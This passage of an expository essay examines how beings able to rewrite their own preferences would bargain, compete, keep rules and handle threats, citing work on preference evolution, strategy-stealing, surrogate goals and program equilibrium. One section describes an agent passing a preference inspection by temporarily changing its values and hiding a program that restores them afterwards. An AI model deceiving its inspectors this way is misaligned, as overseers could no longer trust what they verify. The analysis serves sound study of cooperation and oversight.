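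There may also be no single best utility function. When two agents bargain over $100, one that can't bear to accept less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary agent, but two such agents will get nothing. Miller and colleagues describe a similar case with aggressive and passive types. Suppose an aggressive settler who meets a passive one gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing, two passive settlers get 2 each, and two aggressive ones fight and lose 1 each. If the aggressive share of the settlers is a, aggressive settlers average 4 − 5a and passive ones 2 − 2a. These are equal when a is two thirds, so the settlement would keep both types.

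Miller and colleagues stress that convergence is only a possibility. Even if it happened, the agents might not share values, since each could end up wanting mainly its own survival.

Alliances seem a better way to reach shared values. Suppose Ada cares only about the forest and Ben only about music. To trust each other fully, both rewrite themselves to give equal weight to the forest and music. If they measure both the same way, they will rank all futures alike. Each agrees to the change because it expects to get more of what it originally wanted.

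But a second bargain can undo the first. Suppose a powerful stranger who loves music and hates forests threatens war unless Ada and Ben adopt his preferences. If they fight, they will have 10 units of forest and 10 of music, which they now value at 10. If they join him, they will have no forest and 50 units of music, which they value at 25. So they join him, and Ada comes to hate forests, which she once cared about most, though she agreed to both changes. Miller and colleagues tell this story about agents that want paperclips and thumbtacks. They suggest that an agent could protect itself by refusing any later change that would be worse by its original preferences. But Ben may trust Ada less if her old preferences still influence which changes she will accept.

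### Copying preferences that seem to succeed

The settlers might copy neighbours who seem to be doing well instead of calculating any of this. Sandberg and Fabiano (2017), in *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, simulated a population whose members could copy one another this way, perhaps by taking drugs that changed how much they cared about others.

Their 100 agents each put some weight on their own benefit and some on their partner's, and either weight could be negative. In each of 5,000 rounds, every agent played ten games with random partners, then compared itself with others and moved its weights part of the way towards those of a more successful agent. The weights also had a 1% chance of changing at random. Some versions measured success by how satisfied the other agent was, and others by how satisfied the imitator would have been with the same results. The choice of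 measure made no discernible difference.

With random games, the whole population ended up either wanting both partners to do well or wanting both to do badly. Each state is consistent, because partners want the same result and can usually get it. Two agents that wanted both to do badly would defect in the prisoner's dilemma above and be satisfied with the lowest possible total. A population can therefore share preferences and satisfy them while doing badly by any outside standard.

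Poverty usually prevented this. When Sandberg and Fabiano removed the 5% of agents with the lowest actual benefits and replaced them with typical humans, the second state almost always collapsed. When they removed only about 1%, the population could become a changing mixture of the two. They think a realistic figure for rich countries is below 5%, and quite possibly below 1%. In a settlement where machines kept everyone alive at almost no expense, the figure might be close to zero.

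When the agents played only the prisoner's dilemma, the population swung between mostly cooperating and mostly defecting. Satisfaction sometimes fell as cooperation rose, because agents that had adapted to widespread defection disliked widespread cooperation.

Sandberg and Fabiano also considered one agent that thinks ahead and judges each possible change by its present preferences. Among typical humans, a selfish agent would do better by caring more about others, and a pure altruist would do better by caring somewhat about itself. An agent that cared about both itself and others would have no reason to change. But among agents with random preferences, a selfish agent should become an altruist and then, as an altruist, should become selfish again, so it could switch back and forth forever while making a reasonable choice each time.

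People may be slow to use such drugs. Sandberg and Fabiano cite research in which people were less willing to enhance traits they considered fundamental, such as kindness and empathy. Defenders of goal preservation would expect this reluctance.

The agents in the simulation knew one another's preferences fully, and the simulation left out memory, reputation and conflict between groups. Sandberg and Fabiano warn that groups whose members cooperate closely are often hostile to outsiders, and that a population kind to everyone might lose to groups that were kind only to their own members. In a later thesis, *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (2018), Fabiano also warns that a drug that makes individuals more cooperative could have unexpected effects on groups.

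### Seeing the power to change

Most of this research assumes that a being's preferences stay the same long enough for others to respond to them. Wang and Wu assume that partners and behaviour settle before the mix of preferences changes much. *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change* (Sandholm, 1998) studies a model in which behaviour and preferences change at different speeds. But in the settlement, Ada could show Ben a sincere dislike of breaking promises in autumn and delete it before he asks for his money in spring.

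Ada might not want to delete her hatred of breaking promises, since someone who has that feeling will usually see deleting it as a way of breaking one. Miller and colleagues therefore expect a deceiver to arrange in advance for the change to be reversed. Before rewriting her preferences, Ada could hide a program that would restore the old ones in spring, whatever she wanted by then. An inspection in autumn would find her completely honest. She might even believe she was honest, if she had also erased her memory of hiding the program.

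Suppose inspectors identify 95% of the settlers who are selfish when inspected. If selfish settlers couldn't change their preferences, cooperators would need to make up only about 3% of the population. But if 30% of selfish settlers adopt the right preferences for the inspection and change back afterwards, the inspectors catch only 0.7 × 95%, or about 67%, and the required share rises to about 34%. If half of them do this, the inspectors catch less than half, and selfish settlers do better no matter how many cooperators there are.

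Better inspections of preferences wouldn't solve this, because the inspectors were already right about what each being wanted that day. They would also have to find out what could change those preferences later. They would need to check Ada's own tools, and also whether a friend has the power to undo her changes under one of Bostrom's safety pacts. Such a pact protects Ada from her own mistakes, but it should worry Ben, because her friend could take away her honesty the day before she has to pay.

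Ada could reassure Ben by destroying her tools and cancelling the pact, but then she couldn't correct any mistake she had made. Even then, Ben would have to be sure that nobody else could change her. He can confirm that she dislikes breaking promises now by examining her mind alone, but he may have to search every computer in the settlement to confirm that she will still dislike it in spring.

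## Whether competition decides which values survive

Suppose every settler can see what the others want, and none of them ever changes its preferences. The settlement's values can still change through selection, because some settlers may grow rich or copy themselves faster than others.

Suppose settlers who love the forest own half the settlement's wealth, and settlers who only want to get richer own the other half. Everyone earns 3% a year on their wealth. The forest lovers spend a third of their income on the forest, so their wealth grows by 2% a year, while the others reinvest everything. After t years, the others own (1.03/1.02)^t times as much as the forest lovers.

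| Years | Money lovers' wealth for every 1 the forest lovers own | Forest lovers' share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 500 | 131 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 17,000 | 0.006% |

After 500 years the forest lovers own less than 1% of everything, but they are about 20,000 times richer than when they started. Bostrom points out that competition can wipe a group out or leave it with a shrinking share of a growing total. He thinks a shrinking share would still be a disaster, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. The founders might not mind a shrinking share for the forest, since its owners could easily afford to look after it. But the founders also wanted nobody in the settlement to suffer, and people who shared that wish would have little say over the other 99%.

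Birth rates have a similar effect. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, a Christian group that rejects birth control. Hutterite women averaged nine children, according to figures Eaton and Mayer published in 1953. Hutterite values spread only if the children keep them, whereas an upload's copy starts out wanting exactly what the original wants. Uploads could also double their numbers within days. A single settler who doubled every week would outnumber the other 999 in ten weeks.

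No economy could keep up with that, even one that expanded into space at the speed of light. Unless something limited copying, average income would fall until hardly anyone could afford another copy. At that point, a settler that spent a third of its income on the forest might not survive.

When the differences in growth are small, though, changes of mind can easily outweigh selection. If one in 200 money lovers came to love the forest each year and kept their wealth, and nobody switched the other way, the two groups would end up with roughly equal shares. But settlers who copied their richest neighbours would push the settlement towards loving money much faster than selection alone could.

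### A uniformity that nobody chose

Bostrom described two ways in which competition could remove most of what people care about. In the first, engineers learn to split uploaded minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. Modules that fit a common standard work together more easily, so they attract more customers. An upload rents a better arithmetic module instead of doing its own arithmetic, then does the same with language, and eventually hires a module that reads its goals and makes its decisions. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted.

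The result could be a rich and very complicated society in which nobody is conscious, though Bostrom doesn't claim that this will happen. He allows that the most efficient arrangement might instead be a set of modules made to fit one another, about as complex as a human mind, but he sees no good reason to be confident of that.

In his second scenario the workers are conscious, but they do nothing except dull, intense work. Humans evolved to enjoy jokes, games and dancing because such things once helped them survive and reproduce. If these activities stop helping, beings that spend no time on them will do better.

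One hope is that art and play would survive as signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it, and a settler might write symphonies to show that it had ability to spare. Bostrom doubts this, partly because many such displays exist to attract mates, which uploads don't need. The auditing firms he imagined could also certify a settler's abilities with fewer resources than a symphony would take. And some displays aren't worth preserving. At potlatch ceremonies, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying huge amounts of their own wealth.

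Either scenario would make the settlers much more alike without anyone planning it, whereas a council that imposed uniform values would at least have chosen them. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this kind of unplanned outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced, but no one could choose for humanity as a whole.

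Nor would the winners necessarily share values, since each family of copies might want only its own family to grow.

Even a population that agrees about what is good could drift into such a future, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note in their Forethought essay. Bostrom explains how this could happen to a million people who all want music-loving beings to exist in the far future. Each can see that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else. Assadi observes that a group with one common goal can't have this problem in the strict sense. Both are right, because Bostrom's million people also want things for themselves. The 1,000 founders would be safe from the problem only if their shared values were the only values they had.

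### Copying a rival's strategy

A being can grow without valuing growth for its own sake. The forest lovers in the table fell behind because they spent money on the forest every year. If they had reinvested everything, as their rivals did, they would still own half the settlement's wealth after 500 years and would have 131 times as much to spend on forests as they do in the table.

Assadi traces this argument to Shulman in 2012 and says that the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it the following year. Christiano later gave the name "strategy-stealing assumption" to the idea that beings with good values can do whatever their rivals do, and so have no built-in disadvantage. If that's right, competition would select for behaviour without affecting which values survive.

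A symmetry argument suggests that a majority's values can survive competition. Suppose ten settlers want only to expand, and the other 990 love the forest. The 990 could divide into 99 groups of ten, each doing exactly what the expanders did. If all the groups started with equal resources, there would be no reason to expect the expanders to end up with more than any other group. The forest lovers should therefore keep about 99% of everything, and might do better by working together. But ten forest lovers couldn't copy 990 expanders, because some strategies, such as trading only with one's own kind, work better for a large group.

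In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, Carlsmith separates the values that direct work from the beings that do it. Parents who are bad at fighting can still protect their children by hiring a security guard, even one who doesn't love the children. Ada could likewise own a firm of mindless modules and spend its profits on music, and she would fall behind only if she insisted on doing the work herself.

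Weaker beings might also survive by joining the winning side. Bostrom suggests that in a war over resources, less efficient settlers could bargain for a place in a coalition whose members had permanently committed to it, perhaps by changing their own preferences so that the others could trust them.

There are few clear historical examples of anyone copying a rival in this way for centuries, but that is weak evidence against the settlers doing so, because they can live for a very long time and make exact copies of themselves. People rarely plan so far ahead, and their children often disagree with them. A sixteenth-century noble with strong views about the twenty-first century had almost no way to act on them.

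The founders' values are harder to postpone than a wish for the largest possible forest at the end of time. Ada can plant a new forest in 500 years, but the founders wanted the old one to stand, so somebody has to look after it now. If Ben suffers this winter, no later spending will change that.

### Disadvantages that copying leaves in place

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well fail in important ways. He first sets aside contests that leave everyone worse off, such as arms races. If two sides both want fewer weapons, copying each other's strategy makes things worse, but an agreement both can trust would solve the problem. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

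Other disadvantages come from the values themselves. The table lists most of those he discusses and what might reduce each one.

| Disadvantage | What might reduce it |
|---|---|
| Refusing to lie, cheat or steal | Giving up the refusal, and so part of the values |
| Rejecting a winning method because it causes suffering | Finding another method that works as well |
| Having fragile beings to protect | Better protection |
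| Making sure that copies and successors keep one's values | Cheaper ways to check them |
| Taking time to reflect | Acting first and reflecting later, if nothing irreversible has happened |
| Holding values that are harder to persuade others of | Limiting exposure to persuasion |
| Facing rivals who want expansion for its own sake | Preventing such rivals from arising or growing |

The need to check successors shows how a small disadvantage can build up. Suppose the forest lovers reinvest everything except the little they spend checking that their copies still love the forest, so they grow by 2.9% a year while careless rivals grow by 3%. After 500 years they still have 38% of the wealth, and it would take 5,000 years for their share to fall below 1%. But 3% growth for 5,000 years would multiply the settlement's wealth by a number 65 digits long, so growth will presumably stop well before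 then. Small disadvantages might never have time to matter, unless the competition continues after growth has ended.

Carelessness about successors also has drawbacks. A being whose descendants want something else has gained nothing by its own standards, and its carelessness spreads only if they inherit it. Selection may therefore favour some care about values, though less than the most cautious settlers would like. Carelessness is probably most advantageous where there is a lot of unclaimed land, since whoever expands fastest can take it. Careful beings may do better in a crowded settlement.

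Carlsmith worries most about rivals he calls locusts, a label he later regretted as unfair. They want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and have no further use for what they take. A being that wants to fill the universe with paperclips has a reason to avoid waste, because it needs some matter left to make them from. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Ada can't copy this strategy without destroying the forests she is competing for.

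She can't negotiate an end to the burning either, because burning things is part of what locusts want. They might accept a border if a war would slow them down, but they would have no reason to respect it once they were strong enough to cross it.

Carlsmith admits we don't know how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and fight one another, and any mind that can model itself might be conscious. Some cooperation might survive because it was useful, though he doubts this would include kindness to the weak. There might also be no single winner, because the outcome can depend on the environment, as it would in a fight between a shark and a gorilla. He still thinks the risk is serious enough that the best futures would probably need limits on competition, at least against locusts, though enforcing them could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

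### Whether defence is easier than attack

If Ada can protect what she owns by spending a small part of it on defence, she can fall behind her rivals and still keep her forest. But if attackers have the advantage, she has to keep up with her rivals forever. She might copy the money lovers for 500 years, planning to spend everything on forests afterwards, and then find that it still isn't safe to stop.

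Assadi gives the Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, as a possible example of a people protected by distance. While farmers took over most good land on the continents, the islands were hard to reach, so the Andamanese could keep hunting and gathering. The expansion of the universe may have a similar effect in tens of billions of years, when it will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach.

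Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on fighting in space, and he is surprised by how confident some people are that defenders would win. One commenter on his talk put the chance of defenders winning at perhaps 80%. At those odds, doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average, so the commenter didn't see why Carlsmith expected competition with them to waste so much. The commenter still thought strong precautions would be necessary if defence turned out to be weak, or while nobody knew how strong it was.

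The main reason for optimism is that things in space are far apart. An attacker has to send a large force a long way, while whoever arrived first can prepare. But the most efficient large structures might be too slow to dodge an attack, in which case defenders would have to build smaller or less efficient ones.

An attacker might also trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a change in empty space would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. The commenter who gave the 80% estimate thought it about 40% likely that something like this could be done, but didn't count it as a failure of defence, because the attacker would gain no resources. It would still destroy Ada's forest. Both percentages are personal judgements, and nobody in the exchange offered a calculation to settle the matter.

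Strong defence also protects whoever reaches a star first, which may not be Ada. Suppose locusts travel at 90% of the speed of light and she travels 1% more slowly because she won't burn everything for fuel. If they leave together, the locusts will reach a star 1,000 light years away about 11 years before her, and she may never be able to remove them. Thinking for 50 years before she left would delay her even more. Another comment on the talk warned that a race to launch probes could put those who wanted to reflect at a disadvantage.

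Assadi thinks only three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence. Multiplying the chances that each will be missing, given that the ones before it are missing, gives a minimum probability for such a future, leaving aside extinction. He doesn't argue for particular numbers. For example, if the chances were 50%, 50% and 20%, the minimum would be 5%, and if the last were 60% instead, it would be 15%. The calculation assumes that competition is bound to decide the outcome when all three are missing. A defender of strategy-stealing would deny this, but would have to explain how beings could enjoy what they had won if they could never safely stop competing.

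### Who gains from patience

Selection may also help good values. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility that people who care impartially about others may save more, to help more people later, and may have more children for similar reasons. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year, but altruists save 60% of their income while others save 40%. The altruists' wealth then grows by 3% a year and everyone else's by 2%. These are the growth rates in the first table, but here the altruists end up with more than 99% of the wealth.

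Selection favors whoever spends least now, whatever they are saving for, so the same arithmetic supports both the hope and the fear. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that patience doesn't have to go with any particular morality. Someone might save for 1,000 years to spend the next 1,000 in bliss, or because they believe in a misguided ideology. The Hutterites had large families because they saw them as a divine blessing, not because they had calculated how to help the most people. Today's richest people don't seem especially altruistic either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

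Patience also builds wealth slowly. After 50 years, the altruists in this example would have only 62% of the wealth. If the settlement had made its most important decisions irreversibly by then, selection would have done little to help the altruists. Impatient settlers could also vote to tax savings.

Even if the altruists win, a miser who never spends anything will overtake them once they start to spend. Locusts are like such misers, so altruists who defeated every impatient rival might still lose to the locusts, unless the altruists had become safe from attack before they started spending.

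### What the winners do once they are safe

It would be hard to tell who was right by watching the competition, because the surviving settlers would all be saving, expanding and building defences whether selection had replaced the forest lovers or they were only copying their rivals. An observer would have to examine the settlers' final preferences, or make them safe from one another and see what they did next. If they began planting forests, the forest lovers' values had survived, but if they kept expanding with nobody left to fear, selection had probably changed what the settlement wanted.

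A version of Chassang's simulated farms could test this on a small scale. His farms had to give humans a share of their beer every round, so they could not invest first and give later. A new experiment could start with two equal groups of farms and forbid them to revise their instructions. One group would always invest everything, while the other would invest everything until round 90 and then give everything to humans.

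If the groups were still about equal at round 90 and the second group then paid, copying would have worked, at least for beings that can't change their own preferences. The experimenter could then repeat the experiment and let the farms revise their instructions. If the second group kept up but no longer wanted to pay, it would have competed successfully but lost the value it was competing to preserve.

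## Whether rules hold when the parties can rewrite themselves

Settlers who have lost their shared values to competition could still keep common rules, as Hanson hoped, if each settler gained by following them. Some rules easily meet this condition. For example, if everyone else drives on the left, Ada will too, whatever else she wants, because she doesn't want to crash.

The philosopher David Lewis gave a well-known account of such rules in *Convention* (1969). According to Wikisum's *Lewis*, he defines a convention as a regular way of behaving that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do, where everyone knows all of this. Philosophers usually add that conventions are "up to us", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, because neither human nature nor the rest of the world settles them, so keeping right would have worked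 just as well as keeping left.

Ada could rewrite most of her preferences and still have a reason to keep left, as long as she still wanted to avoid crashes. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a being can even have conventions with its own later selves. If Ada always files her maps the same way, a later Ada with different values can still find them.

But most of the rules the settlers need aren't like this. Ben would like everyone else to respect property while he steals, so he needs some other reason to obey.

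### Punishing a cheat for ever

Ben may have such a reason if he expects to deal with Ada again. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0. Suppose Ada and Ben play this game every year, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever.

Let δ be the weight that Ben puts on the next round compared with this one. It combines how much he cares about the future with how likely the game is to continue. If he counts next year at 90% of this year and there's an 80% chance of another round, δ is 0.72. He can compare two plans:

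- Keeping the rule: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)
- Cheating now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Keeping the rule is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what Ben gains by cheating once, and the bottom is the difference between his payoff from cheating and his payoff when punished. With these payoffs, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5.

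This works even if nobody cares about anyone else. The threat of permanent punishment also turns the game into something like a convention. The table shows Ada's total payoff when δ is 0.6.

| | Ben keeps the rule | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ada keeps the rule | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Ada always defects | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Ada does best by keeping the rule if Ben does and defecting if he doesn't. With these numbers, she should keep the rule if she thinks he is at least 50% likely to keep it. If she were more patient, with δ at 0.9, a chance of about 6% would be enough.

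In a population of 1,000, the settlers also need to hear who has cheated. Suppose each settler deals with a random partner every day and δ is 0.99. If only Ada punishes Ben for cheating her, he gains 2 today and loses about 0.2 in total afterward, because he will rarely meet her again. If everyone hears about it and punishes him, he loses 198.

### Changing what the rule depends on

Suppose Ben, whose δ is 0.6, rewrites himself to care less about the future, and his δ falls to 0.4. Keeping the rule is now worth 3/0.6 = 5 to him, while cheating is worth about 5.7. He will cheat Ada at the next opportunity, even though he likes her no less than before.

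He could also change how the outcomes feel. If he makes himself mind punishment less, so that P feels like 2.5, he needs a δ of 2/2.5 = 0.8 to keep cooperating. His old weight of 0.6 is no longer enough, even though he is as patient as before. Other changes make cooperation easier.

| What Ben changes | Smallest δ at which he keeps the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| He minds punishment less (P feels like 2.5) | 0.8 |
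| He feels guilty about cheating (T feels like 4) | 0.33 |
| He dreads punishment more (P feels like −1) | 0.33 |
| He enjoys cooperating more (R feels like 4) | 0.25 |

If guilt brought T down to 3 or less, Ben would keep the rule even if he cared nothing about the future.

Whether the power to change helps or harms the rule depends on which of these changes he would choose. If he judges them by his present preferences, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents do, he won't cut his δ from 0.6 to 0.4, because that would lead him to cheat, and he now values cheating at 6.5 and keeping the rule at 7.5. If Ada saw the change, she would defect straight away and leave him with 2.5.

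If Ben already has a δ of 0.4, he has a reason to raise it. If he and Ada are both that impatient, they will defect forever, which he values at about 1.7. If they both visibly raised their δ to 0.6, they would cooperate, which he values at 5 even with his present δ. But greater patience would also change how he spends his money and his evenings, and he may not want that. A dislike of cheating would interfere less with the rest of his life. If it made T feel like 4, his present δ would be enough for cooperation.

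Ben might not have to rewrite himself. *Game Manipulators* (2023) treats binding side payments as a way for players to settle their preferences over outcomes before they play. Ben could leave a deposit of 3 with a judge, who would keep it if he cheated. Cheating would then bring him only 2. But the deposit deters him only while he wants it back, and he can change that preference too.

Minding punishment less is a more tempting change, partly because it can wait until after he has cheated. Suppose Ben can make only this change and cares about how satisfied his later selves will be, as Pettigrew thinks he should. If he cheats now and then learns to mind the punishment less, he gets a total of 5 + 0.6 × 2.5/0.4 = 8.75, compared with 7.5 for keeping the rule. So he may cheat before he has changed anything, simply because he knows he can change afterwards. If he instead judged those later years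 by his present preferences, he would count each of them as 1 and keep the rule.

Ada can also weaken the rule by becoming more forgiving. With permanent punishment, a single mistake would end cooperation for good. But if she punishes Ben for only one round, he gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 a year later, so he'll keep the rule only if he cares about next year as much as this year. If she punishes him for two rounds, δ must be at least about 0.62, and for three rounds about 0.54. If she makes herself too kind to punish anyone, even a very patient Ben will cheat her every year.

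The whole settlement faces a similar problem with reformed cheats. It seems pointless to keep shunning Ben once he has rewritten himself to be honest. But if the settlers always welcome reformed cheats back, he can cheat in the morning and reform in the afternoon. This is one reason Miller and colleagues expect reputations to matter less among beings that can rewrite themselves. The settlers could let him back and still fine him more than the 2 he gained.

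### Threats

A being that doesn't mind punishment is hard to bind by rules. It is also hard to threaten, which may give beings that can rewrite themselves a strong reason to stop minding punishment.

Suppose Ben tells Ada to give him 20 units of her wealth, or he will burn part of the old forest. She would count the fire as a loss of 50. She ignores him, because starting it would take him 5 units of effort and gain him nothing once she had refused. But Ben can rewrite himself to hate leaving a threat unfulfilled, and let her see the change. Then she will pay, and he will be 20 better off by his old preferences, so he has a good reason to rewrite himself.

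Ada can protect herself in a similar way. If she makes herself dislike giving in, and counts that dislike as a loss of 40, paying Ben will feel like losing 60, and she would rather lose the trees. The table shows what each of them gets, measured by their original preferences.

| | Ada gives in to threats | Ada never gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Ben makes no threats | Ada 0, Ben 0 | Ada 0, Ben 0 |
| Ben threatens and carries it out if refused | Ada −20, Ben 20 | Ada −50, Ben −5 |

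If Ada changes first and Ben sees it, he has no reason to threaten her. If Ben changes first and Ada sees it, she has no reason to change. So each wants to change first, and the forest burns if they both change before looking at the other.

For immunity to protect Ada, others must also be able to recognise it. Suppose 70% of the settlers never give in, but Ben can't tell which ones. He gains an average of 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5 per threat, so he still benefits from threatening people, and he carries out seven threats in every ten. He would stop only if he thought that more than 80% of them would refuse.

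Threats are also hard to define. Miller and colleagues point out that a barista, too, refuses to hand over a latte unless the customer pays $3.95, and a being that refused every demand of the form "pay or else" could hardly trade. People use milder commitments when they bargain. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) studies players who sort outcomes into categories such as "unacceptable" and "fair" and ignore differences within a category. Someone who insists that she needs a certain sum to pay her mortgage is doing something like this, and it's hard to say whether she is making a threat.

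### How threats can destroy the gains from trade

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that threats could undo much of the good they expect from trade between people with different values. A trade normally leaves both sides better off by their own standards. But if Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources for something he thinks is worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

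Carrying out even a few threats could matter a lot. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that 1% of all resources go into carrying out the worst possible threats and the other 99% go to good uses. If good and bad things count equally, the future's value falls from 100 to 99 − 1 = 98. If bad things count 100 times as much, it falls to 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing.

Kind people may be unwilling to make threats, so wealth would keep moving from them to less scrupulous people, and they could lose heavily even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that superintelligent AI will make "iron-clad contracts" possible, but these wouldn't necessarily help, because a being could presumably use the same technology to bind itself to a threat.

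The settlers could outlaw threats. Existing laws forbid many of them, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that any law could separate threats from legitimate requests well enough to stop the threats that destroy value. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he'll be sad without it, even if this distresses her. Preference modification makes threats and requests harder to tell apart. Ben could rewrite himself so that he will suffer terribly unless Ada gives him her land, then ask her for it. He hasn't threatened to touch her or anything she owns, but if she still holds the founders' wish that nobody should suffer, she has as much reason to give it to him as if he had made such a threat.

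Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into threats closely. They add that there is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

### Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann (2018), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests that a being should defend itself against threats by rewriting itself to care strongly about something that doesn't matter. His example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who wants Ada's wealth can then threaten to make the sphere instead of burning the forest. If she refuses and he makes it, she has lost nothing she originally cared about.

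In the example above, if Ada refused a threat, she would lose nothing by her original preferences, where before she would have lost 50. She might still pay the 20, so the defence doesn't stop extortion itself. Baumann thinks this is partly a strength. If Ada had made herself immune, Ben might have burned some trees to discourage other settlers from doing the same. A surrogate goal leaves him no worse off, as long as the sphere is about as hard to make as a fire and she is as likely to give in as before.

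The details are hard to get right. Ben has to believe that Ada really hates spheres, or he will threaten the forest instead. If spheres become easier to make than fires, he will make more threats. He might also threaten both at once. And if Ada's relatives choose different surrogate goals, he may find it more efficient to threaten the forest they all love.

The surrogate goal is also hard to keep. Anyone who made such a sphere would do it only to threaten Ada, so she could prevent spheres by letting everyone see that she had stopped hating them. Her hatred of spheres therefore gives her a reason to get rid of that hatred, and once she does, Ben will go back to threatening the forest. Baumann suggests that she could also care about keeping her new preferences for its own sake. A commenter on his essay would rather she chose to hate something that also happens naturally, often enough to be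 worth preventing.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran a small test with language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They tried to make a model respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to a threat to spend the same money on harming its user. They wrote 101 scenarios with both kinds of threat and compared four methods. Telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than training it on examples or using a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model detects the harmless threat, translates it into the harmful one, and responds to the translation in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

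The procedure uses a fresh conversation because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in to it. Ada could have the same problem if she remembers why she started hating spheres. The procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. But these models were following instructions or training from somebody else, so the test can't show whether a being would keep such a preference once it was free to delete it.

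### Agents that read each other's code

Repeated games sustain cooperation only among beings that care about the future. Agents that can read each other's source code may be able to cooperate even if they meet only once, as Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). His players submit programs that run on a shared computer, and each program can read the other before choosing. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects, both cooperate.

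The two programs match, so each player gets 3. If Ben hands in anything else, Ada's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium.

He also proved that programs of this kind can enforce any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee themselves against a hostile opponent. Some of these outcomes are very unfair, so a rule that enforces itself isn't necessarily a good one. For example, Ada's program could always cooperate while Ben's cooperates only 40% of the time, which gives her 1.2 on average and him 4.2. She would still hand in that program, because if she handed in any other, his would defect and leave her with at most 1.

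Cooperating only with identical programs is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two copies will defect if a comment is added to one of them, even though the comment doesn't change how it runs. Beings that often rewrite themselves would hardly ever have identical programs.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a sturdier method. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, it looks as though each might wait for the other for ever. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The argument has four steps:

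1. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does.
2. So if there were a proof that both cooperate, both would cooperate.
3. The system can prove step 2 from the text of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds a proof, and they do.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that its proof system proves only true things. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages. Its creators disliked that it cooperates even when it could exploit a program that cooperates with everybody, so they designed PrudentBot to defect in that case. A group of PrudentBots would therefore cooperate among themselves and exploit any program that always cooperated.

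A real program can't search for proofs forever, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used a computer to check results of this kind and also studied programs that get only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information allowed more cooperation, and cooperative programs became more common when successful programs spread.

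Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs play each other, each simulation can start another, but as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains, eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a simulation, and the chain ends.

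A program that always defected against this one would average 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. That is less than the 3 from cooperating if 1 − ε is more than 0.5, which is the earlier condition with 1 − ε in place of δ. Programs that defect only some of the time are harder to deter, and require ε to be at most a third. Oesterheld proved a general correspondence between such programs and repeated games. Each nested simulation takes the place of a future round, so the players don't need to play each other again.

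### When the code can change after the reading

All these results assume that the code a player reads is the code that will run. Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees this, and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) assumes that each side can see the other's "true operating procedures". But the settlers run themselves, so they can change their code after someone reads it, just as easily as they can change their preferences after an inspection. If changes are free, Ada can prove on Monday that Ben will cooperate on Friday, but Ben can still rewrite himself on Thursday so that he defects and gets 5 instead of 3.

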